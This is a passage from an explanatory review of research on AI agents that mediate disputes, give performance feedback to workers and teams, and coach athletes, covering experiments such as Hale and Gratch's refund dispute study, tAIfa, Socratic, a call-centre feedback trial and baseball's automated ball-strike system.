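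GPT-4o always played the buyer, and the sellers learned this only afterwards. Hale and Gratch chose this design because impasses in this scenario typically occur when a seller answers a buyer's anger with anger, and many human buyers don't show any anger. Depending on the group, sellers had an AI mediator, a mediator who was another person recruited online with no professional training, or no mediator.

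The AI mediator consisted of two models. After every message from a disputant, the smaller and faster one, GPT-5 mini, read the conversation and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. It was instructed to look for escalation, deadlock, misunderstandings, unreasonable demands and requests for help. A score above seven triggered the larger GPT-5, which wrote the mediator's message. The disputants therefore had to wait for the slower model only when there was a reason to intervene. The threshold came from earlier tests on recorded disputes, where it had led to more interventions in the disputes that ended in impasse.

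| | AI mediator | Novice human | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
| Opportunities at which the mediator proposed a trade-off | 38% | 7% | none |

The differences in impasse rates are not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that, compared with the novices, the AI's true effect could range from about 30 percentage points fewer impasses to 8 points more. More than half of all the disputes ended in impasse, compared with about one in five when two people had played the same scenario without a mediator, so the AI buyer may have been a harder opponent than most humans.

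The result for emotion is clearer. The researchers added up GPT-4.1's scores for anger, fear and sadness in each message. In the sellers' messages, the average total fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator wrote to 0.18 just after. It did not change significantly around the human mediators' messages.

A mediator tends to step in when tempers are highest, so people might calm down afterward anyway. To check, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the moments in the unmediated disputes at which it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those moments, which is good evidence that the AI's messages had an effect. How much the sellers calmed down is less certain, because the emotion scores are unreliable, especially for fear and sadness. The comparison also covers only the messages next to each intervention, and a seller could calm down for one message and still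 walk away.

### An agent that keeps making offers

The AI proposed a trade-off after more than a third of the disputants' messages. One proposal offered two complete packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise briefly, and the seller would remove the review and give a 20% store credit. A typical human mediator only said that both sides would have to compromise.

Hale and Gratch conclude that language models may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions. They had instructed the model to take a more restrained approach by being neutral, letting the participants resolve the dispute on their own if possible and intervening only if necessary.

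Specific offers can help when a conversation has stalled, but they also reveal what the mediator considers reasonable. Someone who dislikes an offer then has to argue against the mediator as well as the opponent. In the study of Spritz, the more actively students imagined an agent guiding or challenging a team, the more they questioned its neutrality and accountability. A team that wants a facilitative mediator should therefore not rely on the word "neutral" in a prompt. It can use ordinary software to block the mediator's proposals until both disputants have made one of their own or both ask the mediator for one.

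### What a good trade is worth

Proposals matter most when the two sides care about different things. Each side can then trade what matters little to them for what matters a lot, and the extra value both get is called a joint gain. To measure a dispute's potential for such trades, Hale and Gratch had every seller divide 100 points among the four issues. The AI buyer's points were fixed, based on the average of human buyers in earlier disputes.

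| | Refund | Buyer's review | Seller's review | Receiving an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 57 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Average seller | 39 | 30 | 16 | 15 |
| Invented seller | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 |

The average seller mostly wants to avoid giving a refund, while the seller invented here for comparison cares far more about getting the buyer's bad review removed.

The measure, called integrative potential, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of points. The cosine is 1 when both sides have the same priorities and 0 when they care about entirely different issues:

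integrative potential = 1 − (sum of the products, issue by issue) / (length of buyer's list × length of seller's list)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. For the buyer, this is √(57² + 14² + 16² + 13²) = 62.2. For the average seller, it is 53.9. The products add up as follows:

57 × 39 + 14 × 30 + 16 × 16 + 13 × 15 = 3,094

Integrative potential is therefore 1 − 3,094 / (62.2 × 53.9), or about 0.08. Both sides care most about the refund, so there is little to trade. With the invented seller, the products add up to 1,840 and the seller's list has length 72.1, so integrative potential is 1 − 1,840 / (62.2 × 72.1), or about 0.59.

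To score a deal, each side receives its points for every issue it wins, and half its refund points for a partial refund. Two possible deals without apologies compare like this:

| Deal | Buyer | Average seller | Joint points | Invented seller | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn | 73 | 30 | 103 | 70 | 143 |
| Partial refund, both reviews kept | 42.5 | 35.5 | 78 | 15 | 57.5 |

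With the invented seller, the full refund leaves both sides better off than the partial refund, even though the partial refund looks like a fair compromise because each side gives way on the money. Under the full refund, the seller loses 10 points on the refund but gains 70 from having the review removed. With the average seller, the full refund still produces more joint points, but the seller does slightly worse than under the partial refund and so has a reason to refuse. A deal with a high joint total is therefore not necessarily fair.

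In the experiment, the AI's advantage over the novices in joint points grew with integrative potential, as one would expect from a mediator that proposes more trades. The evidence is marginal (p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Walk-aways counted as zero points, so the measure mixes the quality of the deals with the number of disputes that reached one. The analysis excluded disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that the AI did better than no mediator.

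The mediators, both AI and human, could also see the two lists of points. A mediator at work has to discover people's priorities, which may change during the conversation. When the sellers stated their priorities again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at only 0.58 on average (1 would mean an identical order). Tom and Marta could each privately divide 100 points among a few issues, such as advance notice, freedom to edit, credit with the client and an apology, which might show a trade they had missed. But the scoring counts only what an apology is worth to the person who receives it, and Tom may find apologizing harder than any other concession.

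### Onlookers and simulated disputants

An earlier paper by Hale, Kim and colleagues, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, tested whether a model can identify when a dispute needs help. GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded disputes between two people, one exchange at a time, and rated the need to intervene on a ten-point scale. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement, although it had no access to the outcome. When 106 onlookers each compared an intervention by the model with one by a novice human, 71 preferred the model's and 35 the human's.

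The researchers then gave 98 pairs of disputants a live novice mediator. When the mediator intervened, 81% of disputes ended in agreement, and when the mediator stayed silent, 77% did. This difference could easily be due to chance. The mediators also rated their own help more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

Novices who intervened at roughly the moments the model would have chosen had fewer impasses. The rate was 11% in the half of the disputes with the closest match and 29% in the other half. Hale and colleagues take this as a sign that acting like the model improves outcomes, but the difference may also reflect how difficult the disputes were. In a friendly conversation, both the novice and the model stay quiet, which counts as a perfect match, and friendly conversations usually end in agreement anyway. Impasses were also less common when the novices' reasons for intervening matched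 the model's, and that comparison left out the mediators who never spoke. This result is still a correlation, and no disputant in either study dealt with an AI mediator.

Other researchers replace the disputants with language models, which lets them run thousands of mediations. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a simulator, AgentMediation, from 330 real Chinese civil disputes and generated more than 14,000 mediations. All parties accepted the outcome in 82% of cases when they had no particular instructions on how to behave. This fell to 11% when all parties were told to compete and rose to 99% when all were told to compromise.

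Those figures partly measure how well a model follows instructions, since a model told to compromise usually will. Parties instructed to put others' interests first accepted 97% of the settlements but were slightly less satisfied than parties without instructions. If real people behave the same way, an agreeable person like Priya could agree to almost any settlement, and the agent would count it as a success.

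*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested mediators on simulated groups working through negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School. In the hardest setting, where the parties took firm positions, consensus rose by 10.65% with a mediator that looked for emotional, cognitive and communication problems, and by 7.01% with a generic one. Another language model did the scoring. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) inserted mediating messages into hostile Reddit discussions and simulated the users' replies. The replies became less toxic but hardly less argumentative, which may be the right result if the aim is to let people disagree without insults.

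Simulations are an easy way to find obvious faults, such as an agent that interrupts every second message. They can't show whether Marta would trust the agent, whether Tom would later resent a settlement, or whether either of them would keep to it.

### From strangers to colleagues

Tom and Marta still have a report to write together if they fail to agree, whereas a buyer and seller can avoid each other. An agreement is therefore more valuable to them, but a bad one is also more harmful. Marta may accept an unfair rule to end an unpleasant conversation and then withhold her effort for months, while the mediator records the dispute as settled.

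Colleagues also have a shared history, which a role-play lacks. Tom's remark about the outline may really concern a promotion that Marta got last year, and dividing points over the outline will not reveal that. An agreement may also affect someone outside the dispute. If Tom and Marta agree to send each other their changes by private message, they may both be content while Priya finds out about the changes even later than before.

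The refund experiment is therefore most relevant to the practical side of a workplace quarrel, such as who announces a change, by when and to whom. It gives some reason to expect that an agent can calm an exchange for a while and find trades the disputants have overlooked. It provides very little evidence about restoring trust, particularly because only one of the two disputants was human.

An agent that mediates better than an untrained stranger who received a base payment of $3.50 may still do worse than a professional mediator. But many teams have no professional available, and their realistic alternative is a manager who has never mediated either, though one who knows the people and can change their deadlines.

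Employers mostly use AI to help handle disputes and seldom to mediate between the people involved. HR Acuity, which sells software for handling employee complaints, found in its own survey that 70% of employee-relations teams were experimenting with AI or using it to a limited extent in 2025. It expects AI to help with tasks from taking in a complaint to summarising the case, while people make the decisions. The Moderna executive's chatbot that Fortune reported on fits this pattern. Such uses may well save time, but they don't show what happens when two colleagues let an agent mediate between them.

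### Writing the agreement down and checking it later

Specialists in online dispute resolution call the technology a "fourth party" that works alongside the disputants and the human mediator. Its tasks include drafting joint agreements, according to *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025). Drafting suits a language model well because the disputants can check the draft before it takes effect.

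The draft can sound good but give neither person anything specific to do, as in "Tom and Marta will communicate openly about changes." A usable version would be: "Marta may change any section that nobody has started. Before changing another section, she names its writer in the channel and waits until noon the next day. Tom checks the channel every morning. Both will try this for four weeks."

A model may also turn "I could try" into "I will", or add a promise that nobody made. Each disputant should therefore confirm every sentence separately, and Priya should see the rule before it takes effect because it applies to her sections too. The text should leave out blame and anything said in private, and state whether it is binding. In Losey's summary of the Canadian guide, a successful mediation ends in a signed, legally binding agreement, whereas workplace mediation in Britain is usually non-binding.

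After two weeks, the agent can ask Tom and Marta privately whether the rule is working and whether they want to change it. It should not post a list of the days Tom failed to check the channel, because that would turn an agreement between equals into monitoring. Neither Hale and Gratch nor Bergen and Kraus followed their participants beyond the session, so their experiments give designers no results on this kind of follow-up. If the rule has failed, the agent can ask once what got in the way. If the rule fails again, the problem is probably not its wording, and a person should talk to them.

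## Giving performance feedback to workers and teams

A month later, Priya, Tom and Marta are still following the rule about outline changes and are halfway through their next report. An agent that reads their channel could give them feedback on how they are working together. Whoever sets it up must decide whether the feedback concerns the task or the person, whether it goes to one member or all three, whether the others can see it, whether it comes during the work or afterwards, and whether the manager gets a copy.

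The timing and audience of a message change what it means. If the agent privately reminds Tom on Tuesday that he has not answered Priya's question, he can still answer it before the report goes out. If it posts the same remark in the channel after the report has gone out, it reprimands him in public for something he can no longer fix. If it copies in the manager, the manager can use the remark in Tom's next appraisal, and such monitoring can bring the legal duties already described.

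### Why feedback often fails

In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 results from earlier research, based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical person above about 66% of those who received none. But more than a third of the feedback made performance worse, although people who give feedback usually assume that it helps or, at worst, has no effect.

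Chance variation between studies does not explain why feedback sometimes fails. Negative feedback does not explain it either, since Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that telling people about their failures differs in average effect from telling them about their successes. An agent therefore can't avoid the problem by giving only positive feedback.

Kluger and DeNisi explain the effects of feedback by where it directs attention, which can be to the details of a task, the effort someone is making, or the person's own ability and standing. Feedback tends to help less the closer attention moves to the self. If an agent tells Tom that two figures in his table disagree, he looks at the table. But if it tells him that he is careless, he wonders whether this is true and who else thinks so, instead of correcting the table. Praise such as "you are a natural writer" can distract him in the same way,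 because it also draws his attention to himself.

They called this theory preliminary, but it gives designers an easy way to check any automated message, by asking whether it points to something in the work that the recipient can change.

### tAIfa, a feedback agent for chat teams

Almutairi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *tAIfa*, describe an agent that gives teams feedback in Slack. The name is short for "Team AI Feedback Assistant". It works in four stages:

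1. At a scheduled time, the software collects the channel's messages, with names and times.
2. Ordinary code calculates three measures: how similarly members use small words such as "the" and "we", how positive their wording is, and what share of the words each person wrote.
3. A language model receives these figures and the transcript. It also judges whether members draw on one another's expertise, speak as a team, respond promptly and stick to the goal. Then it writes the feedback.
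4. Each member gets a private note with strengths, weaknesses and next steps. The channel gets a public note about the team as a whole.

The researchers tested tAIfa with 54 people, mostly undergraduates, in 18 teams of three. Each team did three ten-minute tasks, ranking items by how useful they would be for survival, for example on a desert island. After each task, all teams saw their score and the experts' ranking, and ten teams also got feedback from tAIfa. The first task therefore shows how the teams compared before any feedback.

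| | Task 1, tAIfa teams | Task 1, other teams | Task 3, tAIfa teams | Task 3, other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation (minutes) | 6.9 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Turns per member | 6.3 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Words per team | 244 | 243 | 275 | 218 |
| Score | 44% | 40% | 57% | 46% |

The tAIfa teams' longer conversations are the best evidence that tAIfa had an effect, because both sets of teams talked for about the same time at first. The evidence from turns is much weaker, because members of the tAIfa teams already took 1.4 more turns than the others before receiving any feedback, and the gap was only slightly larger, at 1.7, in the third task. Almutairi and colleagues also conclude that members contributed more evenly, but a higher average number of turns does not show this.

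Even the result for conversation length is uncertain. The published test appears to count each team's three members as separate observations, although they shared one conversation. A rough recalculation with 18 teams suggests that a gap of 2.3 minutes or more would arise by chance about one time in ten, which researchers would not normally call significant.

The tAIfa teams scored 11 percentage points higher in the third task, but with only 18 teams in the study, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points worse to 38 points better. The study would have needed about 100 teams with feedback and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point effect.

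Members of the tAIfa teams rated their cohesion and satisfaction slightly lower than the others did, though these differences could also be due to chance. *Teaming in the AI Era* (Almutairi, 2025), a summary of doctoral research, had reported higher satisfaction in preliminary results from the same experiment. With so few teams, small differences easily change direction.

Almutairi and colleagues suspect that performance did not clearly improve because the feedback was about communication and offered little help with ranking the items. This explanation fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory. The feedback may also have been too long. The private notes were meant to be about 200 words and the public ones about 300, because people in an earlier test had preferred longer sample messages. Each member had three minutes to read about twice as many words as the team had typically written during the task.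 Over the three tasks, people with tAIfa also reported working harder.

Participants mostly liked the feedback, especially its speed, but one estimated that about 20% of the information was wrong, and others said the agent misunderstood slang. Participants overall were neutral on whether it matched feedback from a human manager. A team copying the design should cut the private notes to a few sentences, and could also drop the measure of small words because people can't sensibly try to improve it.

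### Prompting people when their plans diverge

tAIfa comments when a task is over. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built a coach that intervenes while people can still change course. It looks for moments when teammates are unknowingly following different plans.

In Movers, one of the two test games, two players carry three heavy boxes to a truck. Each box needs both players, but the players can see only part of the map and cannot talk. If they head for different boxes, both waste time.

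The researchers first had 40 people play with a robot teammate and mark where they were heading. From these games, the system learned how people with a particular aim tend to move. In a new game, it works backwards from the players' moves to their probable aims. It then estimates the final score if both carry on, and the score if they adopt the best shared plan. It interrupts only if

expected score with the best shared plan − expected score with the current plans > cost of interrupting + safety margin

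In Movers, the score is 150 minus the number of time steps the team needs. An interruption lowers the score by 1 point, and the coach interrupts only when the expected gain exceeds that point plus a margin of 5. Suppose the players can expect 80 points with their current plans and 90 if they both go for the nearest box. The gain of 10 exceeds 6, so the game pauses and the coach recommends that box. If the figures were 84 and 88, the gain would be 4 and the coach would not interrupt.

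Seo and colleagues then tested the coach on 60 new people, half of whom played without it. In Movers, the coached players averaged 90.8 points after the deduction for interruptions, compared with 78.6 for the others. In Flood, a game about rescuing seven disaster victims, the coached players saved an average of 6.1, compared with 5.3 for the others. Both differences were statistically significant. The coach interrupted only about four times in Movers and twice in Flood. People found it less helpful in Flood, where one complained that a late suggestion had wasted several moves.

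Each team in these tests was one person and a robot, so the results are weak evidence of how colleagues would react to such interruptions from a machine. The coach could also see the whole map, so part of the gain probably came from information the player lacked. Human teammates who can talk might have given each other that information. The method also needs a numerical score and a short list of possible aims, and a report for a client has neither.

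Priya's team could still use the idea without the mathematics. Each morning, the agent could ask all three which section they plan to work on and post only if two answers clash. If Tom means to finish the second chapter and Marta means to cut it, they would find out before he spent the day on it. Asking also avoids the risk that the agent misjudges their intentions.

### Advisers that cheered too much

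The American defence research agency DARPA funded six AI advisers for teams of three in a search-and-rescue game based on Minecraft. A medic, an engineer and a transporter had to find victims in a collapsed building, stabilise them and take them to the right place. An adviser watched and sent text messages to one or more of the players. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages by type and compared the mix each team received with its score in the second of two missions.

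| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Five stabilised victims still need transport | 3% | 0.32 |
| Status of the mission | Three minutes are left | 7% | 0.25 |
| Motivation | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" | 30% | −0.24 |

Teams scored higher when more of the messages they received contained useful facts, and lower when more were encouragement. Williams and colleagues conclude that the motivational messages harmed performance. This is plausible, but the study did not assign message types at random, and an adviser may have sent more encouragement to teams that were already doing badly. Teams that got many motivational messages also got many messages altogether (a correlation of 0.91), so the number of interruptions could have lowered their scores. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best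 teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, along with 11 copies of "Great job adapting your behavior!"

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) looked at each adviser separately in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, which matters because the advisers that gave the most encouragement might have been worse in other ways. A higher share of motivational messages was still associated with lower scores for one adviser's teams and with fewer rescues of critically injured victims for another's. But the researchers examined many such combinations and warn that some results may be false positives.

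These correlations can easily mislead. With one of the advisers, teams that got a larger share of messages about marking rooms on the shared map placed fewer marks. Bendell and colleagues describe this as an effect of the messages, but it seems at least as likely that the adviser sent more reminders to teams that were neglecting their marks.

The safest lesson for an office is that the agent should pass on facts that someone needs and has probably missed. It could point out that Priya's question has had no answer since Tuesday, just as an agent might tell a rescue team that victims are waiting for transport. There is little reason to have it give generic encouragement, even if that does no harm.

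### The call-centre experiment

The best experiment on feedback to individual employees was run in a call centre, where performance is easy to measure in money. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 new employees of a financial company in Asia who phoned people with overdue loans. For a month, each employee received a daily email quoting mistakes from the previous day's calls and suggesting better wording.

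An AI system wrote the emails for half of the employees, and experienced managers wrote them for the rest. Both based their emails on five calls per employee per day. Separately, the company randomised whether an email named the AI or a manager as its source, so 135 of the 265 employees received false information about who had assessed them. The table shows average daily collections in local currency (about seven to the US dollar). Each figure is the group's average from the month before the experiment plus its gain during the experiment.

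| | Email named a manager | Email named the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wrote it | 11,882 | 11,212 |
| A manager wrote it | 10,489 | 9,994 |

Overall, employees collected 12.9% more with feedback from the AI than with feedback from managers. Those who believed the AI had written their feedback collected 5.4% less than those who believed a manager had. The AI's emails listed about 24 mistakes, compared with about 11 in the managers' emails, and suggested more ways to correct each one.

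Employees improved less when they knew their feedback came from an AI, even though its quality was the same. Among those who got the AI's emails, employees who thought a manager had written them stopped making 18 of their early mistakes by the fourth week, while those who knew an AI had written them stopped making 14. In surveys, employees who thought the AI was assessing them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to the AI.

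Among employees who were told the truth about who was assessing them, those assessed by the AI collected 11,212 a day, almost 7% more than those assessed by a manager. The company could therefore be honest and still gain from the AI, though less than by lying.

The job was unusually well suited to automated feedback because the calls were repetitive and the company had a stock of recommended phrases. The managers who gave feedback had no say over promotion or dismissal, so the experiment does not show how people react when feedback affects their careers. The AI predates today's chatbots, and none of the employees had received feedback from an AI before, so the 5.4% is a poor estimate of how much harm disclosure would do now.

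Tong and colleagues found that telling employees their feedback came from an AI did less harm among those who had been with the company longer. They suggest using AI feedback for veterans and human feedback for newcomers. But no one in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, so it did not test how long-serving employees respond.

### Written reviews and live coaching

Managers have since begun using AI for feedback on their own initiative. In a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* (2026). The survey also found that 31% had used it to resolve conflicts in their team and 27% to prepare for an uncomfortable conversation. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41% had used AI to draft or revise reviews, but the questions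 may have differed, so the lower recent figure doesn't prove that the practice is declining.

The call-centre results are a poor guide to annual reviews because the call-centre AI had recordings of the work it was assessing. If a manager gives a chatbot three rough notes about Marta and asks for a full page, the notes will not support some of what it writes. Marta can't tell which sentences reflect her manager's judgement and which the model added to fill the space. Managers can prevent this by writing the overall assessment before asking a model to improve the wording, and by keeping only claims they can back with a specific occasion.

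Live coaching gives people suggestions while they work. Tong and colleagues mention an early case at the insurer MetLife, where an AI program tracked service calls and recommended improvements. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

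The two systems put new employees in different positions, so this need not contradict the advice to keep AI feedback away from newcomers. A suggested reply helps a new employee with a waiting customer, and she can ignore it. A list of 24 mistakes the next morning is a judgement on her during probation, when she has most reason to worry about her job.

### Being honest about the source

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in people and organisations, though less among those who viewed AI favourably. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that the experiments had more than 3,000 participants and that trust fell even among people who already suspected AI was involved.

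The call-centre experiment compared naming the AI with naming a manager, so it did not test whether employers would do better to leave the source unmentioned. An experiment in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) did include comments with no label. Participants read comments and rated how far they trusted the commenter. The average rating was 3.69 when the label named a human, 3.39 for a human with AI, 2.93 for AI alone and 2.83 with no label. Participants therefore trusted unlabelled commenters no more than those labelled as AI. They were judging strangers' comments, and employees may react differently to feedback on their own work, but the result gives employers little reason to hide the source.

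Feedback earned more trust when a human was involved, and an employer can provide that involvement honestly. A manager can read the messages behind the AI's draft, correct it and send it with a note that AI helped. The note has to be true, and it would be misleading if the manager had approved forty drafts in ten minutes and added only a signature.

Lying about the source also carries a risk that a one-month experiment can't measure. If employees find out, they have reason to doubt all their earlier feedback, including feedback that a person really wrote. The call centre kept the secret partly by forbidding staff to share their feedback with one another. In a team like Priya's, somebody would soon notice that all three had got notes in the same style.

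### One message in two versions

Suppose Tom has been writing a lot in the channel and has overlooked a question from Priya. A badly designed agent posts this in the channel on Friday evening, after the report has gone out, and sends the manager a copy:

> Great effort this week, Tom! You are a passionate contributor, but you tend to dominate, and your tone was often negative. You wrote 53% of the messages. Try to be a better listener. Keep going!

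A better one writes to Tom alone on Wednesday morning:

> This is an automated message that only you can see. On Tuesday at 10:05, Priya asked you which cost figures belong in section 4. The channel shows no reply, and she needs your answer to finish the section. Could you reply to her this morning? If you have already told her elsewhere, you can ignore this.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| An unanswered question replaces "you tend to dominate" | Tom thinks about the work instead of his character, and he knows what to do next |
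| The 53% is gone | A high share of messages doesn't show that he crowded anyone out, as he may have been answering questions |
| The remark about his tone is gone | Language models judge emotion in text unreliably, and Tom can't tell which message it refers to |
| The praise and "Keep going!" are gone | They contain no information and make the message longer |
| Only Tom sees it | He can put the matter right without having to defend himself to his colleagues or his manager |
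| It comes on Wednesday instead of Friday | Priya can still use the answer |
| It states that it is automated | Tom doesn't have to wonder whether Priya complained or his manager is watching |
| It allows for a reply elsewhere | The agent reads only the channel, and Tom may have answered her by phone |

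## Feedback and conflict in sports teams

A private note about an unanswered question embarrasses Tom for a moment, but in a sports team, a remark about a player's work can keep her out of the next match. Suppose Dan, who coaches an under-17 football team, leaves Nadia out on Saturday and plays Ellie in her position. The team loses 3–0 in front of parents and classmates. In the changing room, Nadia says loudly that two of the goals were Ellie's fault, and Ellie stops speaking to her.

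Unlike most office workers, Nadia and Ellie have to cooperate at every training session while competing for one position, and Dan chooses between them every week. Anyone can look up the result. The players also depend on adults who pay the fees, drive them to matches and pick the team, so a player who complains about her coach has to consider how it will affect her chances of being picked.

*Conflict Prevention and Resolution in Sport* (Belley-Ranger, Lemelin and colleagues, 2026), a guide for coaches from Université Laval in Canada, lists team selection among the stressful situations that can lead to conflict. It rejects the idea that coaches should stir up rivalry to make athletes improve, and it warns that coaches can contribute to quarrels between athletes by playing favourites or punishing mistakes. Dan may therefore be part of this quarrel even if he has said nothing in it. An agent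 that treats it as a matter between two girls would leave out the decision that started it, and an agent that answers to Dan is poorly placed to raise that decision.

### Does resolving a conflict protect the team?

Athletes who report more relationship or process conflict tend to report lower task cohesion. *Give and take* (2025), a conference paper, examined whether the way a team deals with conflict changes this link. In its first study, of 212 athletes, the link was weaker among those who felt the conflict had been resolved. For task conflict, resolution made no significant difference.

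The researchers used moderated regression, which fits an equation of this form:

cohesion = a + b × conflict + c × resolution + d × (conflict × resolution)

One extra point of conflict then goes with a change in cohesion of b + d × resolution. With invented values of −0.8 for b and 0.15 for d, an extra point of conflict goes with a drop in cohesion of 0.65 for an athlete who rates resolution at 1 out of 5, but only 0.05 for an athlete who rates it at 5. Resolution softens the link between conflict and cohesion when d is positive, because the drop then shrinks as resolution rises.

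This doesn't show that bringing in a mediator would protect a team. Belley-Ranger and colleagues note that cohesion helps teams resolve conflicts, so the causation may be reversed. An athlete who likes her team may also describe both its unity and its handling of a quarrel generously.

The second study, of 141 athletes, compared four ways of handling conflict: cooperating, competing, avoiding the issue and debating it openly. Only competing, in which people try to win the argument, significantly changed how conflict was related to cohesion. It weakened the link between low cohesion and both relationship and process conflict, and strengthened a positive link between task conflict and cohesion.

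This finding is awkward for designers because mediators generally try to get people to cooperate. The Laval guide recommends competing only in urgent situations, such as a violent argument, and warns that it creates tension if a coach relies on it. The finding may arise because athletes are used to contests that somebody wins, or because a quick decision lets everyone get on with the next match. Chance may also have contributed, since four strategies and three kinds of conflict make 12 combinations to test, although all three significant results concerned the same strategy. The evidence is too weak to justify an agent that urges athletes to compete in a conflict, but it is a reason not to assume that what works in an office will work in a sports team.

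### Coaching a movement and mediating a quarrel

AI in sport mostly analyses training data, tactics and movement. Lee, Saiki and colleagues (2026), in *ViSTAR*, describe a system that coaches basketball moves through an augmented-reality headset. It works in three steps:

1. The software reconstructs the player's movement in three dimensions.
2. It compares the position of each joint with an expert's version of the same move and picks out the differences that matter most.
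3. A language model turns those differences into a spoken-style correction.

In two small studies with 16 participants in total, people generally preferred the AI's feedback to a human coach's, especially for spotting posture errors and explaining how to fix them. Lee and colleagues say the sample is too small for strong claims about performance. In their earlier interviews with five players and two coaches, players found "Be more aggressive" confusing but found it helpful to be told to shift their weight to the right foot.

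The method needs an expert's movement to compare with, and there is no such recording of how Nadia should treat the girl who took her place. A camera can measure the angle of Ellie's knee, but not whether she feels blamed.

Only trials with sports teams could show how well an artificial agent mediates between players, or between a player and a coach. Hamada and Kanai only proposed the idea, and the main experiments with AI mediators used strangers and students who were not competing for a place on a team. A club that installs a mediating agent should therefore treat it as an experiment on its own players, and start with tasks in which a mistake does little harm.

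One such task is preparing for a conversation. Belley-Ranger and colleagues suggest that each person work out beforehand what happened (without judgement), how it made them feel, what they need, and what they want the other person to do. An agent could ask Ellie these questions in private and leave the answers in her own words. She might end up asking Nadia to raise mistakes with her privately, which is much easier to agree to than an accusation. A human should then lead the meeting. If Dan's selection is part of the dispute, that person should come from outside the team.

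In an example from the same guide, a well-meaning athlete harms a teammate by going to the coach, without her consent, about something that concerns her. An agent that passes Ellie's worries on to Dan would do the same thing more regularly.

Joking also makes the agent's job harder, because it can be difficult to tell from bullying. Belley-Ranger and colleagues distinguish banter, which goes both ways, from bullying, which is repeated, aggressive and aimed at someone with less power. Two players who give each other rude nicknames may be friends, but if only one of them ever gets the nickname, it may be bullying, and she needs an adult to stop it. Software could count who insults whom in the team's chat, but it would miss insults on the bus and in the changing room.

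### When part of the coach is a machine

Coaches of young athletes are also starting to use AI for mental, emotional and social coaching, according to *AI Coaching in Youth Sports*, a research project at Karlstad University in Sweden. Its researchers are studying what happens to motivation and wellbeing when AI replaces part of the relationship between coach and athlete. The university says the consequences for young people's development are poorly understood.

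There is a good case for AI coaching when young players have no access to individual coaching, as many don't, and their alternative is a video clip. This argument doesn't apply when a club already has a coach and uses AI so that the coach can spend less time with each player. A 15-year-old who has played badly may want to know what was wrong with her footwork, but also whether her coach still believes in her. A language model can write an encouraging answer to the second question, but she knows it has no say in who gets picked.

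Because young players depend on adults, an agent also can't promise them complete secrecy. If a player tells it that a coach hits her or touches her, it has to pass this on to someone other than the coach who can protect her. The club should tell players this before they type anything. If the agent promises secrecy and then breaks the promise, the child may not tell anyone again.

### Who owns an athlete's data

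Athletes already argue with clubs and companies about data much less intimate than private conversations. The 2017 collective agreement between the National Basketball Association and its players' union made wearable sensors voluntary and barred teams from using the sensor data in contract negotiations. In 2021, hundreds of British footballers, led by the former manager Russell Slade, threatened legal action against betting, gaming and data companies that used their performance statistics without consent or payment.

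The basketball dispute is closer to the problem with a mediator. Sleep and heart-rate data can help a coach protect a tired player from injury, but the same data can justify dropping her or offering her less money. Once players suspect this, they have a reason to take the sensor off. With an agent, they would stop being candid. Nadia is unlikely to admit that she has lost confidence if the person who picks the team can read what she tells the agent.

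A club could copy the basketball agreement and forbid any use of the mediator's records in selection or contracts. This rule is hard to check because a coach can't forget what he or she has read, so it is safer to give coaches no access. For minors, a parent's signature isn't enough. Parents may be keener on the team than their child is, and the child should be able to refuse without explaining herself to Dan.

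### Baseball's automated adjudicator

Sport offers a lot of evidence on artificial adjudication, where a machine decides the dispute. In baseball, the umpire behind home plate rules whether a pitch the batter didn't swing at was a strike (inside the strike zone) or a ball (outside it). Players and managers often argue about these calls, and umpires eject those who go too far.

In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which lets a player appeal to a camera-based tracking system. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the system confirms the umpire's call.

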